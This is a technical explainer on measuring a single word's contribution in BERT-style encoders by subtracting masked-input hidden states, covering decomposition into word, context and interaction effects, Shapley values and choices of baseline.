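# Isolating one word's contribution in BERT-type encoders by subtracting masked embeddings

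## What is subtracted from what?

BERT is an encoder, a neural network that takes in text and returns a vector for each unit of that text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced it in *BERT* (2018), a paper from Google, and many later encoders follow its design. Older methods such as word2vec stored a single vector for each word in the vocabulary, so "bank" had the same vector in "bank deposit" and "river bank". BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, using both the word and the text around it. This makes the vectors useful but also hard to take apart, because the 768 numbers that represent "bank" in a given sentence aren't labeled as coming from the word or from its neighbors.

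One way to separate a word's contribution from that of its context is to run the encoder on the sentence twice, first intact and then with the word replaced by a mask token, and subtract the second vector from the first. This removes whatever the two vectors share, and what remains should ideally belong to the word. The method seems to have no founding paper or agreed name, though closely related methods go back more than a decade.

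### From text to hidden states

BERT's tokenizer cuts text into units called tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Many words have their own entry. The tokenizer splits any other word into pieces called subwords, taking the longest opening stretch that is in the vocabulary, then doing the same with what remains. Song, Salcianu and colleagues call this strategy longest-match-first in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*. The tokenizer also adds a [CLS] token at the start of every input and a separator token at the end.

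Each token enters the network as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position in the sequence, and one for its segment, which distinguishes the first text from the second when the input is a pair. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, the sum has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

A layer does two things, following the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, called the Transformer. The first is self-attention. From every token's current vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of all positions, scales the results, converts them into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. For all positions at once this is

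softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and dₖ is the length of a key. Several such computations, the attention heads, run in parallel. The second step is a small feed-forward network that transforms each position separately. After each step the layer adds the step's input back to its output and normalizes the sum, so a token's earlier vector travels upward together with whatever attention has brought in from elsewhere.

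Attention in BERT runs in both directions. The textbook chapter *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) contrasts this with left-to-right language models, where a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This matters for subtraction because hiding a word in BERT can change the vector at every position, including earlier positions that would be unaffected in a left-to-right model.

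A hidden state, written h(x, p, l), is the vector that the encoder holds at layer l for the token at position p of input x, with l = 0 for the input sum. The hidden state of [CLS] is a special case because that token stands for no word. When BERT is trained further (fine-tuned) for a task such as sentiment classification, the classifier takes the final hidden state of [CLS] as its input. People also often use this state as a vector for the whole input, but Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that without fine-tuning it is not a meaningful representation of the sentence. In the original training, it was used directly only to predict whether the second of two text segments really followed the first. RoBERTa, a later encoder, dropped that task but kept the token.

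### Training with gaps

The placeholder in the second run is the mask token, written [MASK], which BERT also received during training. BERT learned mostly by predicting words hidden in ordinary text from the context on both sides, and [MASK] marked the gaps.

In every training sequence, a program selects 15 percent of the token positions at random, and the network has to predict the original token at each of them. The program replaces 80 percent of the selected tokens with the mask token and 10 percent with a random token, and leaves the other 10 percent unchanged. In the paper's example, the last word of "my dog is hairy" usually becomes the mask token, sometimes becomes "apple", and sometimes stays the same, but the network has to predict "hairy" in every case. Out of all tokens, 12 percent therefore become mask tokens, 1.5 percent become random tokens, and 1.5 percent stay unchanged although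 the network still has to predict them.

BERT's training masks only some of the selected tokens because the mask token never occurs in the texts later fed to a fine-tuned model, and a network trained only on masked positions might produce good vectors only there. Under the mixed rule, the input doesn't show which visible words must be predicted or which are random replacements, so the network has to keep a usable vector for every token. Devlin and colleagues add that some selected tokens are left unchanged to bias the vector toward the word actually present.

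Training therefore shapes both embeddings in the subtraction to some degree. The network uses the final hidden state at a masked position to predict the missing word from context. In a small share of cases, training also pushes the final hidden state at an intact position toward the visible word. The word could instead be deleted or replaced with another, but only the mask token was used in training to mark a missing word.

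### The operation on a short input

Call the word under study the target word and all other tokens its context. Let x be the intact input and x∖i the same input with the mask token at position i. The difference vector is

d(x, i, p, l) = h(x, p, l) − h(x∖i, p, l)

The position and the layer are the same on both sides of the minus sign. Only the input differs, and only at i.

*Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the documentation Google published with BERT's code, gives the tokens for the phrase "John Johanson's house". In BERT's terminology, this phrase counts as a "sentence", which can be any stretch of continuous text. The example uses the "uncased" model, which converts all text to lower case. In the tokens, ## marks a piece that continues the word before it.

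| Position | Intact input | "house" masked | "Johanson" masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | [CLS] | [CLS] | [CLS] |
| 1 | john | john | john |
| 2 | johan | johan | mask token |
| 3 | ##son | ##son | mask token |
| 4 | ' | ' | ' |
| 5 | s | s | s |
| 6 | house | mask token | house |
| 7 | separator | separator | separator |

With "house" as the target word, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Tokenize the phrase and find the target word. It occupies position 6.
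2. Run the encoder on the intact input, with its weights fixed, and store the hidden states of all layers. Google's code includes a script that writes them out token by token.
3. Put the mask token at position 6, leave the other seven tokens alone, and run the encoder again.
4. Pick a position and a layer, and subtract the masked run's hidden state from the intact run's.

A problem can arise between steps 2 and 3 if dropout is still on. Dropout, which BERT used in training, sets a random tenth of the activations to zero, so two runs of the same input give different vectors and the subtraction picks up noise. A quick test is to subtract two runs of the intact input, which should give zero up to rounding.

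Most of the choices are implicit in step 4. Eight positions and thirteen levels (the input and twelve layers) give 104 difference vectors from this one pair of runs. Seven of them are zero, because at the input level the two runs differ only at position 6. After the first round of attention, any of the eight positions can differ. The difference vector for "house" is therefore undefined until we specify a position and a level.

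There are two obvious choices of position. The word-position readout takes p = i, here position 6, and measures how the vector at the word's own place changes. The sentence readout takes a vector for the whole input, either the hidden state of [CLS] or the mean of all token states. If the mean is used, the result is the mean of the difference vectors at all eight positions.

### Words in several pieces

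"Johanson" takes up positions 2 and 3, so, unlike with "house", we have to choose how many pieces to mask and which of the two difference vectors to keep.

Masking only the second piece would leave "johan", most of the name, visible. There is good evidence that encoders use such remaining pieces to predict the masked one. The original BERT training picked tokens to mask without regard to word boundaries, which made the task too easy for split words, so Google later released models trained with whole-word masking, in which all pieces of a word are masked together. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) found the same problem when BERT-type models score sentences, where masking one piece at a time inflated the scores of words outside the vocabulary. For scoring, masking the target piece and the pieces to its right worked better than masking the whole word.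 That result does not carry over to subtraction, which requires masking all the pieces because the second run should contain no trace of the word.

Each piece of the target word should also get its own mask token. Replacing two pieces with two mask tokens keeps every later token at its original position, so the two runs line up. However, the masked input still reveals that the missing word had two pieces. This matters when comparing words in a frame, a sentence with one open slot. "House" and "Johanson" have different numbers of pieces, so their masked runs would differ even in the same slot, and part of the difference between their vectors could come from the number of mask tokens. Using only single-token target words avoids this problem but excludes rarer words.

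The original BERT's training replaced a single-token word with a mask token in about 12 percent of its appearances. If the program picks the pieces independently, it masked both halves of a two-piece word in about 1.4 percent (0.12 × 0.12). The network therefore had far less training on a fully masked "Johanson" than on a masked "house", and models trained with whole-word masking may be the better choice for split words. Nobody seems to have checked this for difference vectors.

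The evidence on which piece to read comes from intact hidden states. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) compared ways of turning several pieces into one word vector. The last piece was generally better than the first for morphology and part of speech, but the first was the best choice for recognizing names. The gap between first and last was larger in lower layers, and larger in morphologically rich languages than in English. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) chose between the first and last piece for each task by accuracy on held-out data, and the last piece was better in 98 percent of tasks. The last piece is therefore a sensible default for grammatical properties.

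The mean is the other common choice. The mean of the difference vectors at positions 2 and 3 equals the difference of the two means, so averaging and subtracting can happen in either order. This is not true of another method in use, which takes the largest value in each coordinate.

### From a score to a vector

The idea of removing part of an input to see what changes comes from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a gray square across photographs and recorded the probability an image classifier gave to the correct label. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face.

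Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to words. They erased a word from a film review and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Their networks were recurrent and predate BERT. Some words, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", got negative scores, meaning that the network did better without them.

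This form is still in everyday use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, define a word's importance as the predicted label's probability with the word minus its probability without it. The *Occlusion* tool in Interpreto, a current software library, offers masking, deletion or replacement and credits the method to Zeiler and Fergus.

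All of these measures return one number per word. How that number relates to the difference vector is easy to see for a classifier on top of BERT. Devlin and colleagues multiply the final [CLS] state by a matrix with one row of weights, w, for each label, which gives the label's raw score before conversion to a probability. If masking a word changes the [CLS] state by d, the score changes by

w · h(x) − w · h(x∖i) = w · d

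The number is the difference vector measured along a single direction, the one that matters for that label. Two words can shift the score equally while their difference vectors stand at right angles. A word that leaves the score untouched may still have moved the hidden state a long way in directions the label ignores. (Once the scores become probabilities the equality is no longer exact, but it is still one number standing in for 768.)

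Keeping the difference as a vector preserves its direction. One can then test whether the difference vectors of "house" from fifty sentences point the same way, whether those of nouns and verbs form separate clusters, or whether a probe, a small classifier trained on the vectors, can predict grammatical number from them. None of this needs a task or a label, but it does need access to the network's internals, which Zhang and colleagues' intended users lack because they work through a company's interface.

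In a second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus had already covered the same facial part in five photographs of dogs, subtracted the features of each covered image from those of the original, and called the result a "difference vector". They then counted how often the signs of its entries disagreed between dogs. At layer 5 of their network the disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye and 0.107 for randomly chosen patches, so hiding an eye changed the features in a fairly consistent way from dog to dog. At layer 7 the gap had almost closed, at 0.069 against 0.073. Five images are very few, but the consistency of the change depended on the layer in this test. The same question of consistency across contexts applies to difference vectors for words.

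Work on text encoders has mostly stopped short of subtracting a masked embedding from an unmasked one and keeping the difference as a vector. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) sorts removal methods by how they remove a feature, which model behavior they explain, and how they summarize the effect. The direction of the difference is usually lost in the summary. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares BERT's hidden states at one masked position before and after masking a second word, and keeps the distance between them. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (2023) computes each word's contribution to every element of a sentence vector, relative to an input made entirely of mask tokens, then takes the square root of the summed squares to get one number per word. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language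 Representations* (2020) extracts both the masked and the unmasked vector for a word and studies them side by side, without subtracting.

A recent exception is *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026). Its detector runs a frozen encoder on a text with and without one sentence, then passes the full difference vector and the vector of that sentence encoded alone to a classifier. It deletes a sentence, whereas the method described here masks a word.

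## What is left after the subtraction?

The subtraction removes the context and leaves only the word if a hidden state is the sum of a word part and a context part. BERT's hidden states have this form only before the first layer. From the first layer on, the word and its context affect each other, so some of the context remains after the subtraction.

### Word, context and interaction

Fix a position and a layer, and write h(w, c) for the hidden state there when word w fills the slot in context c. Take several words, counting the mask token m as one of them, and several contexts, and run the encoder on every combination. Each hidden state then splits into four parts:

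h(w, c) = μ + a(w) + b(c) + g(w, c)

Here μ is the mean of all the hidden states. The word effect a(w) is the mean hidden state for w across contexts, minus μ, and the context effect b(c) is the mean hidden state for c across words, minus μ. The interaction g(w, c) is whatever remains of a hidden state after subtracting these three terms, so the split works for any network. Statisticians use the same arithmetic in two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA).

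The intact and masked runs share μ and b(c), so both drop out:

d(w, c) = [a(w) − a(m)] + [g(w, c) − g(m, c)]

The first bracket is the word's effect relative to the mask token's. The second is the word's interaction with this context, again relative to the mask token's. A word's difference vector is the same in every context only if the second bracket is zero.

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state had these (invented) values:

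| | "She rowed to the ___" | "She paid in at the ___" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "bank" | 7 | 7 |
| mask token | 2 | 6 |
| difference | 5 | 1 |

The mean is 7 for "bank" and 4 for the mask token, so the first bracket is 3. The second bracket is +2 in one frame and −2 in the other. "Bank" has the same value in both frames, so all the variation in the difference comes from the masked run. This could easily happen in BERT, where the masked state is a prediction of the missing word and so changes with the context.

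A word's interactions are defined to average to zero across the contexts, so the mean difference vector over all the contexts is exactly a(w) − a(m), here 3. A single difference vector is not enough to separate a(w) − a(m) from the interactions. The word effect also depends on the contexts chosen, so "bank" would have a different one in a sample with many contexts about rivers.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the hidden states of BERT and several other models in a similar way. Their two factors are the position and the whole input sequence, so a word's identity has no separate term and falls largely into the residual. They found a large position effect in BERT, with a norm about three quarters that of the centered hidden states. Both runs in the subtraction use the same position, so the position effect,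 at least, cancels.

Some of the clearest measurements of the interaction's size come from much smaller networks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained six-layer transformers on artificial sequences with six possible tokens. Some sequences were rolls of a biased die, and others came from a Markov chain, where the odds for each token depend on the previous one. The hidden state had one component for the die or chain that produced the sequence, which plays the role of context, and one for the current token. The interaction never exceeded 1.3 percent of the variance that these two factors explained with dice, but with Markov chains it rose from under 0.1 percent in the first layer to 51 percent in the last.

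The contrast makes sense, because the next roll of a die doesn't depend on the current one, whereas the next token in a Markov chain depends on the current token and the chain together. Language is closer to the Markov chain, so a large interaction in BERT's upper layers is plausible, although Yan and colleagues' networks read only from left to right, while BERT reads in both directions.

### Before attention

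At level 0, the hidden state is the sum of a token, a position and a segment vector. The position and segment vectors are the same in both runs, so the difference at the target word's position is exactly the word's token vector minus the mask token's, and contains no information about the context. At every other position, including [CLS], the difference is zero.

BERT normalizes this sum before the first layer, as Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) note in *How to Dissect a Muppet*. Layer normalization turns a vector y into

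γ ⊙ (y − mean(y)) / s(y) + β

where s(y) is the standard deviation of y's entries, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The problem for subtraction is s(y), which depends on the whole vector and so differs between the runs. Say it is 2 in the intact run and 1.5 in the masked one. A shared component of 3 then becomes 1.5 in the first and 2 in the second, and the subtraction leaves −0.5 instead of zero.

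Some of the position and segment vectors thus reappear in the difference at the target word's position. The difference does not yet contain information from other words, because layer normalization treats each position separately. If code returns the level-0 states after normalization, their difference will already include these parts of the position and segment vectors.

### One attention head

Other words enter the difference through attention. In a simple example, a first-layer head computes its output for [CLS] by attending to just three tokens, two neighbors and the target word. The neighbors have value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the target word has (2, 2), and the mask token that replaces it has (0, 0). The target word gets twice the weight of each neighbor, while the mask token gets the same weight as each neighbor.

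| | First neighbor | Second neighbor | Target slot | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 0.25 × (1, 0) | 0.25 × (0, 1) | 0.5 × (2, 2) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Masked | 0.333 × (1, 0) | 0.333 × (0, 1) | 0.333 × (0, 0) | (0.333, 0.333) |

The difference, (0.917, 0.917), has two parts. The direct part comes from replacing the word's value with the mask token's at the word's original attention weight: 0.5 × [(2, 2) − (0, 0)] = (1, 1). The other part comes from the neighbors. Attention weights must sum to one, so when the target slot loses weight, each neighbor's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.333. This contributes (−0.083, −0.083) to the intact-minus-masked difference. If the mask token's value were not zero, the change in the target slot's weight would add a third part.

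If the first neighbor's value changes from (1, 0) to (4, 0) and everything else stays the same, including the word, its value and all the weights, the outputs become (2, 1.25) and (1.333, 0.333). Their difference becomes (0.667, 0.917), which is shorter than before and turned by about nine degrees. This change is an interaction in the sense of the ANOVA split, and it comes from the neighbor's value alone.

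Adding neighbors also reduces the word's weight. With ten equally scored neighbors instead of two, the target word's weight falls from 0.5 to 2/12, and the direct part shrinks from (1, 1) to (0.33, 0.33). Other things being equal, a word will have a shorter difference vector at [CLS] in a long sentence than in a short one, so raw vector lengths are a poor basis for comparing sentences.

At the target word's own position, masking also changes the query, so the attention weights there shift for a second reason. From the second layer on, queries, keys and values can differ between the masked and unmasked runs at every position.

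*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) treats this shift in weights as a reason not to remove tokens from the input. Its alternative, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero inside a layer but leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay fixed. For left-to-right models, *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) goes further and splits the final hidden state exactly into one vector per input token plus a bias term. This method holds the attention weights, normalization scales and activation-function slopes at their values from the intact run. In the example head, both approaches would attribute (1, 1) to the target word, whatever the neighbors' values.

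This is a fair objection to the subtraction if the aim is to find out how much of a vector came from the word. But a word like "not" may also change which other words the network attends to, and with fixed attention weights that influence is counted in the neighbors' shares. Running the encoder again with a mask token measures the whole effect of replacing the word, including its effect on how the network processes the rest of the sentence.

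### The rest of the layer

After attention, BERT adds each token's earlier vector back and normalizes the sum, y. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) shows that the result splits exactly into one term per input token plus a constant. But every term is divided by s(y), the standard deviation of y's elements, which depends on all the tokens. If masking the word changes s(y), a neighbor's contribution will not cancel in the subtraction, even if it was the same vector in both runs before normalization.

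The same decomposition suggests that context enters the word's own position gradually. Kobayashi and colleagues split the output of each attention block in BERT-base into a part from the other tokens and a part from the earlier vector at the same position. Comparing the norms of the two parts, they found that the other tokens contributed about 19 percent on average. But the earlier vector already contains context from the layers below, so context accumulates over the model's twelve blocks.

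The feed-forward network comes last, when the vector at each position already mixes word and context, and it applies a nonlinear function to that mixture. A simple function of this kind replaces negative numbers with zero. If the word adds 1 to a coordinate where the context supplies 2, the function returns 3 with the word and 2 without it, a difference of 1. If the context supplies −2, the function returns zero both times, so the difference is zero even though the word still adds 1.

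This nonlinearity is substantial in BERT. Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear approximation to each feed-forward network in BERT-base, using almost 900,000 tokens from European Parliament proceedings. The approximations left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

They also wrote each hidden state as an exact sum of four terms, one each for the input vector, attention, the feed-forward networks and the learned biases. The input term dominates at first, but by the last layer it makes up only 0.045 of the hidden state. Its share may be larger in the difference between the unmasked and masked embeddings, where much of the rest cancels. Even so, the difference taken at the last layer probably contains little of the clean word-minus-mask vector from level 0.

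The biases don't fully cancel either, even though they are constants, because later normalizations rescale them differently in the two runs. The only exception is the β of the most recent normalization, which does cancel fully.

### Two words in one frame

None of this matters for one common kind of comparison. Put two words, u and w, into the same frame c, and subtract one difference vector from the other:

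d(u, c) − d(w, c) = [h(u, c) − h(m, c)] − [h(w, c) − h(m, c)] = h(u, c) − h(w, c)

The masked state cancels exactly at every position and layer, with no assumption about the network. However, the masked inputs must be identical, which rules out comparing words with different numbers of subword pieces.

Within a frame, subtracting the masked state only shifts all the hidden states by the same vector. Distances between words stay the same, and so do clusters based on those distances. A linear probe with an intercept can fit the difference vectors exactly as well as the raw states. Measuring how "house" differs from "houses" in "The ___ burned down" doesn't require the masked run, and neither does averaging that difference over a hundred frames, because the mask term cancels in each one.

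Unlike distance, cosine similarity can change when the same masked state is subtracted from two hidden states, because it depends on where zero is. For example, the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the masked state is (10, 0), subtracting it gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The distance is 2 both before and after subtraction. If words in the same sentence frame have a much lower cosine similarity after subtraction, the drop may therefore reflect only the shift.

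Masking does real work when the frames differ. For one word in two frames, c and k,

d(w, c) − d(w, k) = [h(w, c) − h(w, k)] − [h(m, c) − h(m, k)]

The second bracket is the change in the masked state from one frame to the other, used to estimate how much the hidden state would have changed anyway. The estimate is good if the context shifts the mask token and the word in the same way. If it shifts them differently, the subtraction can add variation, as in the "bank" example, where it turned two equal values into 5 and 1.

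### Masking more than one word

Adding the difference vectors of several words does not generally give the effect of masking those words together, so the vectors can't be treated as shares of the sentence.

In "The keys are here", both "keys" and "are" mark the plural. Suppose one coordinate of the [CLS] state is 1 if the input contains at least one visible plural word and 0 otherwise. Masking either word alone leaves the coordinate at 1, because the other is still visible. Both single-word differences are therefore zero, yet masking the two words together changes the coordinate by 1. Single-word differences can also sum to more than the joint effect. Suppose another coordinate detects the idiom "break a leg" and is 1 only when "break" and "leg" are both visible. Masking either word changes it to 0, so the single-word differences sum to 2, while the joint effect is again 1.

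For two words A and B, the discrepancy between the sum and the joint effect is

I = d(A) + d(B) − d(A and B) = h(x) − h(x∖A) − h(x∖B) + h(x∖AB)

where x∖AB is the input with both words masked. I is also A's difference vector with B visible minus A's difference vector with B masked. It is −1 for the plural and +1 for the idiom.

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured the norm of this interaction in BERT, relative to the norm of the intact output. It used output probabilities instead of hidden states and replaced the removed words with padding tokens, which normally fill up short inputs. The interaction was stronger between nearby tokens, and stronger within idioms and other fixed expressions than between average pairs at the same distance. Difference vectors of neighboring words are therefore probably the least safe to add. However, a norm has no sign,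 so the measure can't distinguish words that duplicate each other from words that complete each other.

Researchers can study the discrepancy itself. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) splits the hidden states of an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, into parts that belong to particular words. It uses the error of that additive split to measure how strongly the words depend on each other.

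The standard way to share out a joint effect is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Start with all the words masked, reveal them one at a time in some order, and record how much each word changes the hidden state when it appears. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With two words there are two orders, so A's share is

½ [h(x) − h(x∖A)] + ½ [h(x∖B) − h(x∖AB)] = d(A) − ½ I

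Each word thus gets half of the interaction, and the shares always sum to the joint effect. "Keys" and "are" get ½ each. The formula applies to each coordinate separately, so the result is a vector.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) uses a case like the plural to argue against removing one item at a time. If two representations do the same job and the network needs only one of them, removing either alone suggests that neither matters. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem outside language with inexact copies, in a forecasting network given two input series with a correlation of 0.98. Removing one series at a time credited the pair with 50 percent of its joint value, while Shapley values credited it with 104 percent. When the correlation was 0.20, the two methods gave indistinguishable results.

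A single difference vector needs two runs, but exact Shapley values for twenty words need over a million, one for each combination of masked and visible words. In practice people sample random orders for unmasking the words, and each order takes 21 runs. Zhao and colleagues pair every order with its reverse, which gives the exact answer from a single pair if words interact only two at a time. There is no reason to expect that limit in BERT's layers, so an encoder would need more samples. The approach is still feasible on a large scale. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* used Shapley values to divide responsibility among masked positions in 247 probing tasks.

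Covert and Lundberg consider the Shapley value the most complete summary of a model's behavior, but warn that users may find it hard to interpret. The two examples above show one reason. Each word gets ½ in both the plural and the idiom, although the plural's two words are redundant and the idiom's are both indispensable. The plain difference vectors distinguish the two cases, at 0 for the plural's words and 1 for the idiom's.

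*MinShap* (2026) gives an example with a chain of three variables, in which each is the previous one plus noise and only the last directly affects the outcome. The first variable adds nothing once the others are known, but its Shapley value is still positive because it is informative in the orders where it is added first. The simple difference is the right measure of what a word adds to an otherwise complete sentence, whereas Shapley averaging also includes what the word adds when other words are missing.

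Shapley averaging also depends more heavily on the mask token. Across all orders, an average of half the other words are still masked when a given word is unmasked, compared with about 12 percent of tokens in BERT's training. Many of the hidden states in the average therefore come from inputs unlike any in BERT's training.

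## What does the mask token stand for, and would another baseline change the answer?

In the "bank" example, the word had the same value in both frames, and all the variation came from the masked run. This can happen because the encoder fills a masked slot with a prediction of the missing word. The difference vector at the word's own position therefore compares the word with whatever the context made likely.

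### The prediction in the slot

BERT's training ties the final hidden state at a masked position to a prediction. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, write the probability of word v in context c as

p(v | c) = exp(eᵥ · h) / Σᵤ exp(eᵤ · h)

where h is the final hidden state at the masked position, eᵥ is the token vector of v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (BERT's code puts one small extra layer between h and the dot products.) To predict well, the network needs an h whose dot products match the log-probabilities of all the words, up to a constant.

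At level 0, the masked state is only the sum of the mask token's vector and the position and segment vectors, so it contains nothing about the sentence. It takes on context as it passes through the layers. Meng and colleagues traced this in RoBERTa-base on 5 million tokens by counting the dimensions needed to capture 90 percent of the variance, and the count for masked positions rose with depth. The baseline is therefore a fixed placeholder at the bottom of the network and a full prediction at the top.

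For a predictable word, the prediction and the word should be close, which would make the difference short. Suppose the masked state is the average of the states that the possible words would have produced, weighted by their probabilities:

h(m, c) = Σᵥ p(v | c) h(v, c)

Then the difference vector for word w is

d(w, c) = (1 − p(w | c)) × [h(w, c) − h(others, c)]

where h(others, c) is the weighted average over all words except w. A word with a probability of 0.5 keeps half of its contrast with the alternatives, and a word with a probability of 0.98 keeps only 2 percent.

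BERT can often predict a masked word from its context. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) masked single words in film reviews, sentence pairs and longer reading passages, and BERT's first guess was the original word 49, 59 and 65 percent of the time, respectively. Its correct guesses had an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. Many of these predictable words matter. For example, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", yet human annotators marked the word as important for seeing that the sentence contradicts "A group of people prepare cars for racing".

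The averaging assumption may fail in the last layer, though, because BERT also learned to make predictions at some visible words. If "hot" is visible at a selected position, the program either kept the original word or inserted "hot" at random. It keeps 10 percent of the selected tokens and randomly replaces another 10 percent, but only one random replacement in 30,000 is "hot". By Bayes' rule, seeing "hot" should multiply the odds that the original was "hot" by about 30,000, whatever the context.

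| Probability from context | Odds when masked | Odds when visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | about 1.5 million to 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | about 30 to 1 |

The dot products in the formula are on a logarithmic scale, so in both rows the word's score would rise by about 10.3 relative to every other word. If predictions were perfect at both kinds of position, the last-layer difference therefore wouldn't vanish for a predictable word, even though its probability barely changes. Training does little to correct a real network's scores once the probability is close to one, so the pattern probably holds only loosely. Measurements are needed to determine whether difference vectors shrink with predictability, and in which layers.

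The masked state also contains a component that comes from the mask token itself. When Meng and colleagues fed RoBERTa the same texts with and without mask tokens, the hidden states occupied fewer dimensions without them, especially in deeper layers. They conclude that the network reserves some dimensions for mask tokens. Subtracting a masked state adds the negative of this component to every word's difference vector, which could make unrelated words look similar. Subtracting the average difference vector of many words removes the constant part of the component, but not the part that varies with context.

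### What changes with the baseline

Within one frame, the same masked embedding is subtracted from both words, so it cancels when they are compared. Any other fixed replacement that keeps the positions aligned would also cancel, so changing the baseline can't change how the two words differ. It can change the lengths and cosines of the vectors left after subtraction, and any comparison across frames.

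| Baseline | What it holds fixed | What it disturbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask token | Positions and other tokens | Adds a prediction and a mask-specific part |
| Deletion | Other tokens | Moves every later token; often breaks the grammar |
| Blocked attention | Positions and other tokens | Shifts attention weights; leaves the word at its own position |
| Unknown token | Positions and other tokens | Adds a placeholder for text outside the vocabulary |
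| Zero vector | Positions and other tokens | Gives the network an input it never met in training |
| Random word | Positions and other tokens | Adds another meaning, usually out of place |
| Sampled word | Positions, other tokens and usually grammar | Adds a likely word's meaning; varies between draws |
| Weighted average | Positions and other tokens | Shrinks the difference for predictable words |
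| Zeroed values | All tokens, and the layer's attention weights | Leaves the word at its own position |

Deleting the word doesn't work for the word-position readout. Deleting "house" from "John Johanson's house" moves the separator into position 6, so a subtraction there would compare "house" with a separator. Deletion also gives every later token a new position vector, which adds a change unrelated to the word's meaning. Blocking attention to the word avoids the shift. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) does this by setting the word's entry in the attention mask to zero, so that no position attends to it. The word's own vector still passes through the layers at its own position, so this baseline suits only readouts at other positions.

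The unknown token is BERT's symbol for text that its tokenizer can't build from the vocabulary. Since the tokenizer splits most rare words into pieces, the symbol is uncommon in ordinary English, and it probably appeared much less often than the mask token during BERT's training.

A zero vector isn't neutral either. BERT adds the position and segment vectors to it and then normalizes the sum, which scales those two up because there is no word vector. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a DNA sequence classifier in *What You Read is What You Classify*. They shrank token vectors toward zero and expected a fully zeroed input to give every class about the same probability. It didn't when the classifier averaged the hidden states of all tokens, because the zeroed positions still produced nonzero hidden states. They had to zero those states too before averaging, a step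 that a classifier reading [CLS] doesn't need.

With a random word as the baseline, the difference vector is the contrast between two words. BERT has seen such inputs, since 1.5 percent of its training tokens were replaced with random ones. A single random word is a noisy baseline, but the states can be averaged over a fixed list of words. If the ANOVA split uses the same list, the average state in a frame is μ + b(c), and subtracting it removes the context effect and leaves exactly a(w) + g(w, c). This baseline also avoids the mask token, although many words on the list will make no sense in the frame.

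### Averaging over likely words

Input marginalization gives the likely words more weight. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, introduced it for text classifiers. Write x[i←v] for the input with word v at position i. The probability of label y without the original word is then

p(y | x without word i) = Σᵥ p(v | x∖i) p(y | x[i←v])

BERT supplies p(v | x∖i) from the masked input, and the classifier supplies the other factor. A word's score is the log-odds of y for the intact input minus the log-odds of this average. The same step works on hidden states:

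d̄(x, i, p, l) = h(x, p, l) − Σᵥ p(v | x∖i) h(x[i←v], p, l)

Here the masked run provides only the probabilities, and all the subtracted states come from inputs with real words. At the word's own position, the second term is the average that the masked state was assumed to equal above. A single run with the mask token can therefore estimate this average, but the error is unknown because the layers are nonlinear. The full sum needs over 30,000 runs. Kim and colleagues dropped words with a probability below 0.00001, which left 791 words on average, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum.

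Kim and colleagues compared input marginalization with replacing words by the padding token (which they call "zero" after its number in the vocabulary) or the unknown token. On film reviews, neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with the padding token. They also replaced the highest-scoring words with words sampled from BERT and tracked the fall in the predicted probability. The area under this curve, where smaller is better, was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for the padding token.

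The word probabilities mattered a great deal. Equal probabilities for all words gave inaccurate explanations, and plain word frequencies were only slightly better. In one example, training BERT further on film reviews cut the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007, presumably because the word became easier to predict. So a word's score depends on the language model as well as the classifier.

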